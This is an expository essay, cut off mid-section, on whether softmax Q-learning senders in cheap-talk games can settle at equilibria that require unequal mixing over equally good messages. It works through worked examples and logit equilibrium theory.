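# Which equilibria softmax learners can reach, and why some that need unequal mixing over equally good messages drop out

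## Cheap talk, softmax learning and the claim that some equilibria cannot be learned

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would do better by changing only their own. Many games have several Nash equilibria, some have infinitely many, and the definition doesn't explain how players reach one rather than another. One way to study this is to replace a player with a learning rule, have it play the game repeatedly, and see where its behaviour settles. Some rules cannot settle at some equilibria. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) argues that an algorithm that gives advice sends two messages equally often when they give it the same payoff, so it cannot settle at an equilibrium that requires it to send one more often than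 the other.

### Mixed strategies and indifference

The claim depends on a fact about players who choose at random. For example, a train passenger can buy a ticket for 3 euros or ride without one, and an inspector can check the carriage or not. A passenger caught without a ticket pays 30 euros. A check takes effort worth 1 euro to the inspector and brings in 5 euros if the passenger has no ticket. If the inspector never checked, the passenger would never buy a ticket, so checking would be worthwhile. But checking would be wasted effort if the inspector always did it, because the passenger would then always buy a ticket. The only equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to actions. The inspector checks one time in ten, and the passenger rides without a ticket one time in five.

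At those probabilities the inspector earns nothing on average from checking (5 × 0.2 − 1 = 0) and nothing from leaving the carriage alone. The two must be equal, because if one action earned more, the inspector would take it every time instead of mixing. But an inspector who earns the same from both actions would do just as well checking always, never, or every other time. The equilibrium rate is one in ten because the passenger would pay every time if the inspector checked more often and never if the inspector checked less.

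A player who mixes must be indifferent between the actions in the mix, and so has no incentive to keep to the probabilities that the equilibrium needs. Game theorists mostly accept this, because they treat an equilibrium as a consistent arrangement and don't need to explain why the inspector picks one in ten. A learning rule, however, determines what a player does when two actions are equally good. An inspector whose rule gave equally good actions equal chances would check half the time, and the passenger would buy a ticket every day.

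### The Crawford–Sobel game

Such ties are common in communication, where several words can mean the same thing. Cheap talk is communication in which messages affect payoffs only through the receiver's response. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example in which a sender sees whether the world is in condition A or B, each with probability one half, and a receiver has to choose the matching action. Both earn 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Without communication they earn 0.5 on average. With two messages and an agreed code they earn 1, and the reversed code works equally well. There is also a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because the receiver has no information to act on and would ignore the sender's messages even if they became informative.

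In that example the two players want the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the case in which their interests may differ. Their model, usually called the Crawford–Sobel game, is still the standard one. The sender observes a number, the state, that the receiver does not see, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that determines both players' payoffs. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which segment of the range the state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

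In the usual textbook version, the state x is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The receiver wants an action y equal to x, and the sender wants y equal to x + b, where the bias b measures how far apart their interests are. A sender whose state lies on the border between two segments must be indifferent between the two messages, so with squared losses each segment must be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, for example, two segments can have lengths 0.3 and 0.7. At the border, the sender wants the action 0.4, and the receiver's two possible actions, 0.15 and 0.65, are both 0.25 away from it. Since the lengths must add up to 1, the number of segments N must satisfy 2bN(N − 1) < 1. Garrido-Merchán calculates that this allows at most three segments at a bias of 0.05, two at 0.1, and only one, which is babbling, at 0.25 or more.

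The tie at a border doesn't matter in the continuous game, because the state falls exactly on a border with probability zero. In a game with finitely many states, a state on a border can occur with positive probability, so how the sender breaks the tie changes what the messages mean.

Calvano and colleagues use a finite version because their learner needs a finite table to fill in. There are K equally likely states, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and as many messages as states. The sender's loss is (y − x − b)², the receiver's is (y − x)², and each player's payoff is the negative of their loss. The receiver minimizes its average loss by answering each message with the expected value of the state given that message. With K = 5, the states are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the sender uses a message only in states 0 and 0.25, the receiver answers it with 0.125. A pool is a set of states in which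 the sender sends the same message or messages. If all five states form one pool, the outcome is called babbling. The receiver then answers every message with 0.5, and its average loss is 0.125, the variance of the state.

When b = 0, the sender can reveal every state and neither player has any reason to deviate. Full revelation remains an equilibrium under a small bias, because the action for the next state up would exceed what the sender wants by more than the truthful action falls short of it. This holds for b up to half the distance between neighbouring states, or 1/(2(K − 1)), which is 0.125 for K = 5. At b = 0.2, a sender in state 0.25 wants the action 0.45. Telling the truth leads to 0.25 and sending the next state's message leads to 0.5, which is much closer, so the sender exaggerates and full revelation is no longer an equilibrium. There is still a coarser equilibrium, in which state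 0 has its own message and the other four states share one. The receiver answers these messages with 0 and 0.625, and in every state the sender prefers the answer it gets to the other one.

Calvano and colleagues use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which the receiver also responds reasonably, given some belief, to messages that the sender never sends.

### The learner

In their model the sender is an algorithm. It does not know the payoff functions, and it has no theory of the receiver. It uses Q-learning, one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices from the rewards they bring. The program keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state x and message m. The entry Q(x, m), the Q-value, is its running estimate of what message m pays in state x. After each round it changes the single entry that it has just tried:

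new Q(x, m) = (1 − α) × old Q(x, m) + α × (u + β × the highest Q-value in the next state)

Here u is the payoff just received, to which the model adds random noise with mean zero. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If the entry is −0.10, the payoff is −0.02, α is 0.1 and β is 0, the entry moves to −0.092. The theory requires α to shrink over time, slowly enough that the estimate can still reach any value and fast enough that the noise averages out. Setting α to 1/n on the n-th trial of an entry meets both conditions and makes the Q-value the average of all the payoffs so far.

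The discount factor β sets the weight on future payoffs, and a continuation payoff is today's payoff plus the discounted future. In this game, today's message has no effect on future payoffs, because each round has a new state, independent of the last, and no receiver remembers earlier rounds. For a given table, the term with β therefore has the same average value for every message, so it raises or lowers all the Q-values together and doesn't affect the sender's choice. Calvano and colleagues set β to 0 in their baseline, where two messages have equal continuation payoffs when they give the same payoff today.

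Q-learning fills in the table but does not specify how to choose from it, so the model uses a softmax policy, which chooses each message with probability proportional to exp(Q-value / temperature). A softmax learner is one that keeps a table of Q-values and chooses in this way. Suppose three messages have Q-values of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9 in some state, and the temperature is 0.1. Dividing by the temperature gives 10, 10 and 9. The exponentials of these numbers are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. At a temperature of 1, the same Q-values would give 0.34, 0.34 and 0.31, which is close to choosing uniformly at random. At 0.01, the worst message would have a probability of about 0.00002, and the other two would split the rest equally.

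Adding the same amount to all the Q-values in a state doesn't change the probabilities the formula gives, so the constant from β drops out. The ratio between the probabilities of two messages is exp(d / temperature), where d is the difference between their Q-values. Two messages with equal Q-values are therefore equally likely at every temperature.

The model adds uniform exploration, a small fixed probability ε of sending a message drawn at random, regardless of the Q-values. With ε = 0.1, the probabilities 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16 become 0.41, 0.41 and 0.17. Exploration keeps every entry of the table in use, so the learner continues to learn the payoffs of messages it would otherwise neglect. Both ε and the temperature may start high and decline, but in the theory both stop at small positive values. The learner therefore still sends inferior messages occasionally, and it can come close to an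 equilibrium without matching it exactly.

The receiver in the model is a succession of short-lived people who do not learn. They know the algorithm's current policy, including its exploration, and give the best answer to it. They can't tell an exploratory message from a deliberate one, so they shade their answers towards the middle even if the sender otherwise reveals every state. With ε = 0.1, they answer the message for state 1 with 0.95. A message sent only through exploration is equally likely to come from any state, so they answer it with 0.5.

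In the original game, the receiver can hold almost any belief after a message that is never sent. The second effect removes this freedom. For example, with K = 5 and b = 0, suppose the sender uses one message in states 0 and 0.25 and another in states 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The receiver answers 0.125 and 0.75, and this is an equilibrium if the receiver treats each unused message like one of the two in use. With exploration, the receiver answers an unused message with 0.5, so the sender would rather send one in state 0.5, and the equilibrium fails.

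Calvano and colleagues conclude that a Q-learning sender can implement only cheap talk, even when the receiver knows the sender's policy. In Bayesian persuasion, a related model, the sender commits to a reporting policy in advance, the receiver responds to the policy as a whole, and the sender benefits from taking that response into account. A Q-learner cannot benefit in this way because it updates one entry at a time from the payoff that the message just earned. This update does not account for how changing the policy in one state alters what the same message earns in the others.

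### The claim and what it would rule out

Their first theorem shows that if learning converges to a single policy, that policy is close to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In a remark directly after it, they note that under softmax two actions with "the same continuation payoff are assigned equal probability in the limit". They conclude that the learner "cannot sustain equilibria that rely on finely tuned mixing over payoff-equivalent messages", which rules out any equilibrium that needs unequal mixing across messages with the same payoff.

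Calvano and colleagues don't prove the remark and evidently regard it as immediate from the softmax formula. They rely on it later, when their argument about which policies survive learning assumes that a sender who is indifferent between several messages in a given state sends all of them equally often. The University of Waterloo issued the work as a working paper dated 12 February 2026 and marked it as a first version. The university's repository lists it as an unreviewed preprint.

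Some of the exclusions the claim implies would be harmless. Two messages form a payoff tie if, at a given equilibrium, they give the sender the same payoff in some state. Under babbling, all messages tie in every state. In the static game, the sender can babble with any mix of messages, as long as it uses the same mix in every state. For example, it can always send the first message, or send the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. A softmax learner with equal Q-values can babble only by sending all K messages equally often. The receiver answers 0.5 in each case, so both players' payoffs stay the same.

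Calvano and colleagues themselves give a stranger case. With b = 0, let the sender use one message in the two extreme states, 0 and 1, and another in all the states between. The second message carries a good deal of information about the state, but the receiver can't use it because the average state is 0.5 after either message. Both messages are therefore equally good for the sender in every state, yet the equilibrium requires the sender to always use the one assigned to that state. A softmax learner would send both equally often in every state, and the result would be babbling.

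The claim matters most where the probabilities affect the receiver's answers. Take three states, 0, 0.5 and 1, a bias of 0.0375 and, for simplicity, only two messages, "low" and "high". State 0 sends "low", state 1 sends "high", and the middle state sends "low" with probability 2/3 and "high" with probability 1/3. The receiver answers each message with the expected state, which is 0.2 after "low" and 0.875 after "high". In the middle state the sender wants the answer to be 0.5375. Both answers miss this by 0.3375, so the sender is indifferent and this is an equilibrium. If the middle state instead sends the two messages equally often, the answers become 0.167 and 0.833. "High" then misses by 0.296 and "low" by 0.371, so the sender is no longer indifferent. I call an equilibrium knife-edge if, like this one, it holds only when the sender sends tied messages with particular probabilities that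 no incentive enforces. If a tie really does force a softmax learner to split its messages evenly, the learner cannot be at this equilibrium.

The argument does not affect full revelation with b = 0. Each state has its own message, and any other message brings a worse answer, so no messages tie for best. The claim does not apply to strict equilibria, in which every player would lose by any deviation.

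How much the claim excludes depends on what "in the limit" means. If it means the long run of learning at a fixed temperature, the claim is correct, because two messages whose Q-values end up exactly equal have equal probabilities. But the temperature in the theory is meant to be small, and one can also let it fall towards zero. The Q-values of two messages might then differ slightly at every positive temperature and become equal only in the limit. In that case, the formula for the ratio does not imply that their probabilities become equal.

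### Resting, staying and arriving

"Cannot be learned" can mean three things, which Calvano and colleagues treat separately in their appendix. One is that the learner cannot rest at the equilibrium. A rest point is a set of Q-values that further learning leaves unchanged on average. The condition is circular because the Q-values determine the softmax policy, the policy determines the receiver's answers, and the answers determine each message's payoff, which must equal the Q-value we started with. Babbling with K = 5 and b = 0 meets this condition. Suppose all five Q-values in state 0 are −0.25, the payoff from an answer of 0.5, and the Q-values in every other state equal the payoff from that same answer. The learner then sends all messages equally often, so the receiver answers 0.5 and the payoffs equal the Q-values.

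A learner that reaches a rest point may not stay there, because noisy payoffs and its own experimentation keep moving its Q-values slightly away. A rest point is stable if the learner returns to it after any small disturbance. According to the paper's stability results, babbling with aligned interests is a rest point but is not stable.

Stability also doesn't guarantee that a learner will reach an equilibrium. In Garrido-Merchán's two-condition game, the code and its reverse are equally good, and there is no reason to expect one to be more stable than the other. A single run can end at only one of them, and which one depends on the starting Q-values and chance events early in play. An equilibrium is learnable in this last sense if learning has a positive probability of ending there, either from some starting point or from all of them.

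The remark about payoff-equivalent messages concerns whether an equilibrium is a rest point of softmax learning. If the remark is correct for a given equilibrium, it would rule that equilibrium out without any need to check stability. An equilibrium that it doesn't rule out may still be unstable.

Four checks, made in order, determine whether a softmax learner can learn a given equilibrium. The first is whether the learner can stay at the equilibrium when the temperature is fixed and the tied messages have exactly equal payoffs. The second is whether small payoff differences can support the unequal probabilities as the temperature falls. The third is whether the learner returns to the equilibrium after a small change to its Q-values. The fourth is whether the result depends on the learning rule, because softmax splits evenly between equally good messages and other rules treat equal payoffs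 differently.

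## First check: can a softmax learner rest at the equilibrium?

The first check compares the probabilities an equilibrium requires with those a softmax learner would produce at the same payoffs. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines a finite version of the game and requires the sender to send only optimal messages in each state, given the receiver's replies. When two messages are optimal, every split between them meets this condition, but a softmax learner's Q-values produce only one split.

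The check has four steps.

1. Work out the receiver's reply to each message, and from the replies the payoff of every message in every state. For a message that the sender never uses, take the average state as the reply, because exploration leads receivers to answer it that way.
2. In each state, list the messages that tie for the highest payoff. Include tied messages that the equilibrium never sends in that state.
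3. Write beside each tied message the probability that the equilibrium needs. A probability of 0 or 1 counts like any other.
4. Replace these probabilities with equal ones, which is what softmax gives to equal payoffs, and work out the replies again.

An equilibrium without ties passes at step 2. If the replies in step 4 differ from the original ones, the learner cannot rest at the equilibrium. If the replies stay the same, so do both players' payoffs, although the pattern of messages may change. Synonyms are the simplest case. Suppose there are two states and four messages, and the sender uses the first two messages in one state and the last two in the other. The equilibrium allows any split within each pair. Softmax splits each pair evenly, and the receiver still learns the state.

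The check takes an equilibrium as given and, beyond that, needs only a table of payoffs. Finding equilibria can be much harder. Babichenko and colleagues prove that even approximating the highest payoff a sender can get in equilibrium is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every large game.

### The rest-point condition

Step 4 relies on the condition that at a rest point every Q-value equals the payoff its message actually earns. Calvano and colleagues describe how the Q-values move on average with a differential equation:

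rate of change of Q(x, m) = probability of sending m in state x × (payoff of m in state x − Q(x, m))

Exploration keeps the first factor above zero, so the rate is zero only when the second factor is zero. So the condition holds even for messages that the learner rarely sends.

Putting payoffs in place of Q-values in the softmax formula gives the odds between two messages at a rest point:

probability of m / probability of m′ = exp((payoff of m − payoff of m′) / temperature)

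Equal payoffs give a ratio of exp(0), which is 1. Read the other way round, the formula gives the payoff gap that a ratio of r requires:

payoff gap = temperature × ln r

For odds of 9 to 1 at a temperature of 0.01, one message's payoff must exceed the other's by 0.01 × ln 9, or about 0.022. At a temperature of 0.1, the gap must be 0.22. Calvano and colleagues lower the temperature to 0.0001 in their simulations, so a gap of 0.00022 is enough. Longer odds need only slightly larger gaps, because the logarithm grows slowly. At a temperature of 0.01, odds of 99 to 1 need a gap of 0.046. No finite gap makes the softmax part of the policy send a message with certainty.

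The formula describes the softmax part of the policy. Exploration pulls uneven odds slightly towards even ones and can never make even odds uneven.

Calvano and colleagues also express the condition another way, by showing that a rest point is an equilibrium of a modified game. In that game, a message with probability p earns the sender a bonus of temperature × ln(1/p), which is larger for rarer messages. At a temperature of 0.01, a message sent one time in ten gets a bonus of 0.023, and one sent nine times in ten gets 0.001. Payoff plus bonus must be the same for both, so the common message has to earn 0.022 more in the original game.

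In the three-state knife-edge equilibrium from the first section, the sender in the middle state sends "low" with probability 2/3 and "high" with probability 1/3. At a temperature of 0.01, a softmax learner sends "low" twice as often as "high" only if the payoff from "low" is 0.0069 higher. The two payoffs are equal at the equilibrium, so a softmax learner cannot rest there. The second check tests whether slightly different probabilities could create a gap of the right size.

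Three constructed examples, A, B and C, show what happens when an equilibrium fails. Each allows only two messages, which keeps the arithmetic short.

### Example A: a border state that must not mix

The states are 0, 1, 2 and 3, all equally likely, and there is no bias, so each player's loss is the squared distance between the reply and the state. The sender sends L in states 0, 1 and 2, and H in state 3. The receiver replies with the average state, which is 1 after L and 3 after H. States 0 and 1 are closer to the reply of 1, and state 3 matches the reply of 3. State 2 is one unit from both replies, so both messages are equally good for the sender there. Neither player can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium.

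The only tie is in state 2, where the equilibrium needs L with probability 1 and softmax would give 1/2. Let q be the probability of L in state 2, and keep the other states as they are. The reply to L is then (1 + 2q)/(2 + q), and the reply to H is (5 − 2q)/(2 − q). Their distances from state 2 are 3/(2 + q) and 1/(2 − q).

| q, the probability of L in state 2 | Reply to L | Reply to H | Payoff of L in state 2 | Payoff of H in state 2 |
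|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 2.91 | −1.07 | −0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.67 | −1.44 | −0.44 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 | −2.25 | −0.25 |

Any departure from q = 1 makes H the better message for state 2. When state 2 sometimes sends H, the reply to H moves down towards 2, and the reply to L moves away from 2 because a larger share of L messages now comes from the low states.

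The learner can rest at a q above 1/2 only if L has a higher payoff than H, which L never does. It can rest at q = 1/2 only if the two payoffs are equal, but H's is 1.00 higher. The learner therefore cannot rest at or near this equilibrium.

Uniform exploration breaks the tie in the same direction, even if the learner otherwise always sends L in state 2. With ε = 0.01, the replies become 1.003 and 2.970, and sending H yields a payoff about 0.05 higher.

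The learner leaves the equilibrium as its Q-values move toward the actual payoffs. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and the entries for state 2 are −0.89 for L and −1.11 for H. The difference of 0.22 gives odds of 9 to 1 for L. At those odds, the actual payoffs are −1.07 for L and −0.83 for H, so the entry for L falls and the entry for H rises. When each has covered half the distance to its payoff, the entries are about −0.98 and −0.97, and the learner sends H slightly more often than L. H's payoff is then far higher than L's, as the row for q = 0.5 shows, so the shift toward H speeds up.

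It ends with the pools {0, 1} and {2, 3}, to which the receiver replies 0.5 and 2.5. In state 2, the payoff is −0.25 for H and −2.25 for L. At a temperature of 0.1, this gap of 2 gives odds of exp(20), or nearly 500 million to 1, in favour of H, so the Q-values and the policy are consistent. State 1 has the same gap in favour of L. The new pattern has no ties and is better for both players, because the average loss falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

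This kind of tie appears whenever a pool has exactly two more states than its neighbour. In a pool of n neighbouring states, the top state lies (n − 1)/2 steps above the reply to its own pool. If the next pool up has k states, its reply lies (k + 1)/2 steps above that state. The two distances are equal when n = k + 2. If n > k + 2, the sender in the top state prefers the next pool's message, so the pattern is not an equilibrium. If n < k + 2, the sender strictly prefers its own pool's message. When the upper pool is the larger one, the same argument applies to its bottom state.

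Calvano and colleagues prove the general version for their model. When one pool has two more states than its neighbour, the probability that the border state sends the larger pool's message goes to zero as the temperature and exploration shrink, so the learner ends with two pools of equal size. They use this to derive one of their conditions on what the learner can learn without bias, that neighbouring pools differ by at most one state.

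In Example A, softmax splits evenly between tied messages, but the learner doesn't stay at that split because splitting evenly breaks the tie.

### Example B: a pool with a hole in it

Now let the states be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, again equally likely, and again with no bias. The sender uses message A in states 0 and 4 and message B in states 1, 2 and 3. This is a small version of the pattern in the first section that separates the extreme states from the rest. The receiver replies 2 to both messages, so either message yields −4 in states 0 and 4, −1 in states 1 and 3, and 0 in state 2. The messages tie in every state, yet the equilibrium requires the sender to choose one of them with certainty in each.

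As in the first section, softmax turns the pattern into babbling. Here the replies and the average loss stay at 2. Only a second listener who wanted to know whether the state was extreme would notice the change.

A learner that starts near the pattern gradually drifts away from it. If it sends the assigned message nine times in ten at a temperature of 0.01, the two Q-values in each state must differ by 0.022. Both messages actually earn the same reward, so learning closes the gap. The reply to A stays at 2 throughout, because the policy uses the same message probabilities in states 0 and 4, and likewise in states 1 and 3. On average, the learner therefore moves to uniform babbling. Random noise will break this symmetry, and the third check covers whether the learner stays at babbling.

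Calvano and colleagues rule out such patterns with a general argument about holes. They call a policy connected if, whenever the sender uses a message in two states, it also uses that message in every state between them. The policy in Example B is not connected, because the pool for A has a hole from 1 to 3. Crawford and Sobel had already shown that every equilibrium is connected when the bias is positive, so the argument is needed only when there is no bias.

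If the policy is not an equilibrium, some state strictly prefers another message. For instance, suppose states 0, 1 and 3 send A, and states 2 and 4 send B. The reply to A is 1.33 and the reply to B is 3. State 2 is closer to the reply to A, and state 3 is exactly the reply to B, so the learner switches the messages of both states, which gives the connected pools {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4}. If the policy is an equilibrium, the states in the hole are indifferent, as in Example B. Softmax then sends the missing message in those states as often as the other one, which fills the hole.

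With squared losses, the second case can occur only when the two messages get the same reply. If the replies differ, only one point on the line is equally far from both. If that point lay inside the hole, one of the two states that send A would be closer to the other message's reply, so the sender would do better by switching messages in that state.

The rest-point condition gives a more direct proof that doesn't depend on exact ties. Let a and c be the replies to messages A and B. With no bias, the gap between their payoffs in state x is

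(c − x)² − (a − x)² = 2(a − c)x + c² − a²

The x² terms cancel, so the gap is a straight line in x, and a bias only shifts it. At a rest point, the log odds of A against B equal the gap divided by the temperature, so they are also a straight line in x. As the state increases, the odds can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay constant. They cannot favour A at both ends and B in the middle, so no rest point resembles Example B at any temperature.

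With more than two messages, the same holds for every pair. It follows that if the softmax part of a policy at a rest point sends a message at least half the time in two states, it sends that message at least a third of the time in every state between them. (For each rival message, the odds against the first message between the two states are no higher than at the less favourable end. The combined odds are at most 1 to 1 at either end, so between the two states they are at most 2 to 1.)

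### Example C: a sender whose payoff ignores the state

The sender in Examples A and B cares about the state, but many advisers do not. A salesperson on commission, for example, wants to make the sale whatever the product is like. Game theorists call such preferences state-independent, and a softmax learner with them cannot rest at any informative equilibrium.

Suppose there are two equally likely states, 0 and 1. The receiver still replies with the expected state, but the sender's payoff is (y − 0.4)², where y is the reply. The sender might be an adviser who earns a fee when a client moves away from a current position of 0.4 in either direction. Under babbling, the reply is 0.5 and the sender earns 0.01.

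The sender does better by sending H with probability 0.4 in state 0 and 0.933 (exactly 14/15) in state 1, and L otherwise. The expected state is then 0.933/(0.4 + 0.933) = 0.7 after H, and 0.067/(0.6 + 0.067) = 0.1 after L. Both replies are 0.3 away from 0.4, so both messages give the sender a payoff of 0.09. The sender is therefore indifferent between them in both states, and this is an equilibrium.

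In state 0 the odds of H against L are 2 to 3, so at a temperature of 0.01, H's payoff must be 0.004 lower than L's. In state 1 the odds are 14 to 1, so H's payoff must be 0.026 higher than L's. But a message's payoff depends only on the reply, and the receiver replies without knowing the state. The payoff gap between H and L is therefore the same in both states and cannot meet both requirements.

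The argument generalizes in a few steps:

- At a rest point, each Q-value equals the payoff of its message. That payoff does not depend on the state, so the rows of the table for different states are identical.
- Softmax turns identical rows into identical probabilities, and exploration adds the same amount in every state. The sender therefore uses the same mix of messages in all states.
- Messages sent in the same mix everywhere carry no information, so the receiver replies to all of them with 0.5.
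- All messages then pay the same, and softmax sends them equally often.

Uniform babbling, with a payoff of 0.01, is therefore the only rest point. The proof doesn't assume a low temperature, and it works for any finite number of states and messages. It also works for payoffs other than (y − 0.4)², as long as the sender's payoff depends only on the reply and the receiver has a single best reply under babbling. Calvano and colleagues assume a sender that wants the reply to track the state, so Example C lies outside their model, but the proof uses only their update rule, the softmax policy and a receiver who sees just the message.

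### Communication that depends on indifference in every state

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, show that when the sender doesn't care about the state, every message in use must give the sender the same payoff, because otherwise the sender would send only the best one. Communication with more than one message in these games therefore requires a tie in every state.

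Their leading example is a think tank that advises a lawmaker. One of two reforms is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 for reform 1 and 0 for the status quo, whichever reform is good. The lawmaker passes a reform only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4, and is indifferent between passing it and keeping the status quo at exactly 3/4. If the think tank always named the good reform and the lawmaker believed it, the think tank would do better by recommending reform 2 every time. In equilibrium, it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when reform 1 is good. When it recommends reform 2, the probability that reform 2 is good is therefore exactly 3/4, and the lawmaker passes it half the time. Both recommendations then give the think tank an expected payoff of 1.

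To rest at the equilibrium, a softmax learner playing the think tank would have to recommend reform 2 with probability 1 in one state and 1/3 in the other, even though both recommendations give it the same payoff in each state. At its only rest point, it recommends each reform half the time in both states. The lawmaker then keeps the status quo, and the think tank gets 0. If the think tank could commit to a reporting policy in advance, it would get 5/3.

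The example illustrates the main theorem of Lipnowski and Ravid. The sender can get a given payoff, no lower than that from babbling, in equilibrium exactly when some reporting policy, honest or not, yields at least that payoff after every message. The sender does this by making the more favourable messages less informative until they yield no more than the worst one. In Example C, full honesty would draw the replies 0 and 1, which give the sender 0.16 and 0.36. Since the worst message yields 0.16, an equilibrium with that payoff must exist. In it, the sender uses H always in state 1 and one time in four in state 0, which lowers the reply to H to 0.8, and that reply also yields 0.16. No equilibrium gives the sender more, because at least one reply must be 0.5 or lower, and no such reply yields more than 0.16.

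Example C has a range of equilibria, with replies equally far above and below 0.4 and payoffs from 0.01 to 0.16. The softmax learner can rest only where the payoff is lowest, at 0.01.

The problem can arise even when the sender doesn't randomize. In another of their examples, a broker knows an investor's ideal holding of an asset and earns a fee on every trade. Suppose the ideal holding is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the investor holds 0.5 and the fee is 0.05 per unit. The broker says only whether the ideal is above or below one half. The investor then moves to 0.7 or 0.3 (the fee discourages moving all the way to 0.75 or 0.25), and the broker earns 0.01 either way. The broker always sends the same message in a given state, but is indifferent between the two messages in every state. In a version with finitely many states, a softmax broker could rest only at babbling, where the investor wouldn't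 trade and the broker would earn nothing.

Such ties are easy to find when the sender knows several things at once. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, prove that a sender with state-independent preferences can always influence the receiver if the state has at least two dimensions, such as the qualities of two products. Suppose the possible qualities are points in a square, and the sender says only on which side of a line through the middle the true point lies. The two messages lead to different estimates, and one may give the sender a higher payoff. As the line turns gradually through half a circle, the two sides swap places and the payoff difference changes sign, so at some angle the difference is zero and the sender has no reason to lie.

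When the state has a single dimension and the sender always prefers a higher reply, this is impossible, because two messages that give the sender the same payoff must get the same reply. The restriction does not apply to Example C, where the sender's payoff first falls and then rises as the reply increases.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh calculate how much a seller of two products gains by saying which one is better. The two qualities and the value of the buyer's outside option are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the seller says nothing useful, the buyer expects a quality of 1/2 from either product and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which product is better, the buyer expects that product to have a quality of 2/3 and buys it with probability 2/3. Both sides gain, but a softmax seller that earns the same from either sale cannot rest at this equilibrium, and its probability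 of a sale would be only 1/2.

They also construct equilibria with more messages. They divide each side of the line again to get two pairs of messages, placing the new lines so that both messages in a pair give the sender the same payoff. If one pair still has a higher payoff than the other, the sender sometimes sends one of that pair's messages where the other belongs, just often enough to make all four payoffs equal. If the sender prefers extreme estimates to average ones (strictly quasiconvex preferences), each further round of division raises its payoff. A human expert could therefore benefit from a longer and more detailed speech if the mixing was exactly right, but a softmax learner can't rest at any of these equilibria.

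A sender can sometimes earn more by babbling. In one of their auction examples, a seller can say which of an object's two attributes is stronger. This information helps the object reach the bidder who values it most, but it also weakens competition between bidders. In the case they work out, expected revenue with n bidders is 2n/(3(n + 1)) if the seller communicates and 1/2 if the seller babbles. Communication therefore raises revenue to 0.56 with five bidders but lowers it to 0.44 with two.

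The result for state-independent senders is exact at every temperature, but it holds only if the sender's preferences ignore the state completely. Suppose the sender in Example C earns an additional k × x × y, where x is the state and y the reply, so that a high reply is worth slightly more in state 1. The payoff gap between H and L is then larger in state 1 than in state 0, so the softmax odds can differ between the states. At a temperature of 0.01, a k of about 0.05 is enough for a rest point close to the original equilibrium, with replies of about 0.70 and 0.09. The required k shrinks in proportion to the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.001 it is about 0.005. A learner with a very low temperature could therefore rest near an informative equilibrium even if its payoff depended only slightly on the state, but it might not return there after a disturbance.

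## Second check: does the answer change as the temperature falls?

The first check assumes that tied messages have exactly equal payoffs. At a positive temperature, their payoffs may differ slightly at a rest point close to an equilibrium. For a softmax learner to send one message r times as often as another, the first message's payoff must exceed the second's by temperature × ln r. With r fixed, this gap shrinks to zero as the temperature falls to zero.

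So the fact that two payoffs become equal in the limit does not settle the odds between them. The odds depend on how fast the gap closes compared with the temperature:

| Size of the payoff gap | Odds at temperature 0.01 | Odds at temperature 0.0001 | Odds in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature squared | 1.01 to 1 | 1.0001 to 1 | Even |
| Temperature × ln 9 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Square root of the temperature | 22,000 to 1 | More than 10⁴³ to 1 | One message gets everything |

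The remark by Calvano and colleagues is right if the payoffs are fixed numbers. *On the stability of the logit dynamics in population games* (2023) states the general result that softmax choice approaches an even split over the best actions as the noise vanishes. In a game, however, payoffs depend on the players' probabilities, which change with the temperature, so any row of the table is possible.

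### Logit equilibrium

The standard tool for this problem is logit equilibrium, in which every player's probabilities are the softmax of the payoffs they face. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced it as a model of people who make mistakes, with a mistake less likely the more it lowers the player's payoff. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (Gui and Taşkesen, 2025) also uses an equivalent description, in which each action's payoff receives a random shock and the player takes the action with the highest resulting payoff. Independent shocks from an extreme-value distribution produce the softmax formula.

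Logit equilibria exist at every positive temperature. As the temperature goes to zero, they approach Nash equilibria, because an action that stays worse than another by some fixed amount loses all its probability. This argument doesn't restrict how the best actions share the probability, but McKelvey and Palfrey showed that logit equilibria approach a subset of the Nash equilibria. The second check is whether a given equilibrium belongs to that subset.

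When all players are softmax learners, the rest points of learning are the logit equilibria. *An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games* (2011) proves this for players who observe only their own payoffs. In the cheap-talk model, only the sender uses softmax and the receiver plays an exact best response, so the rest points are logit equilibria with one noisy player. The reasoning about limits still applies.

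A game with a single Nash equilibrium always passes this check. Logit equilibria exist at every temperature, and as the temperature falls they can only approach a Nash equilibrium, so they must approach that one, whatever odds it requires. The ticket inspector game in the first section is an example. If the inspector and the passenger both use softmax, the inspector's payoffs from checking and not checking at a low temperature differ by just enough to keep the rate close to one check in ten.

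### Asymmetric matching pennies

A game with simpler payoffs shows how this works. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row earns 9 at (Up, Left), 1 at (Down, Right) and nothing otherwise. Column earns 1 in the two cells where Row earns nothing.

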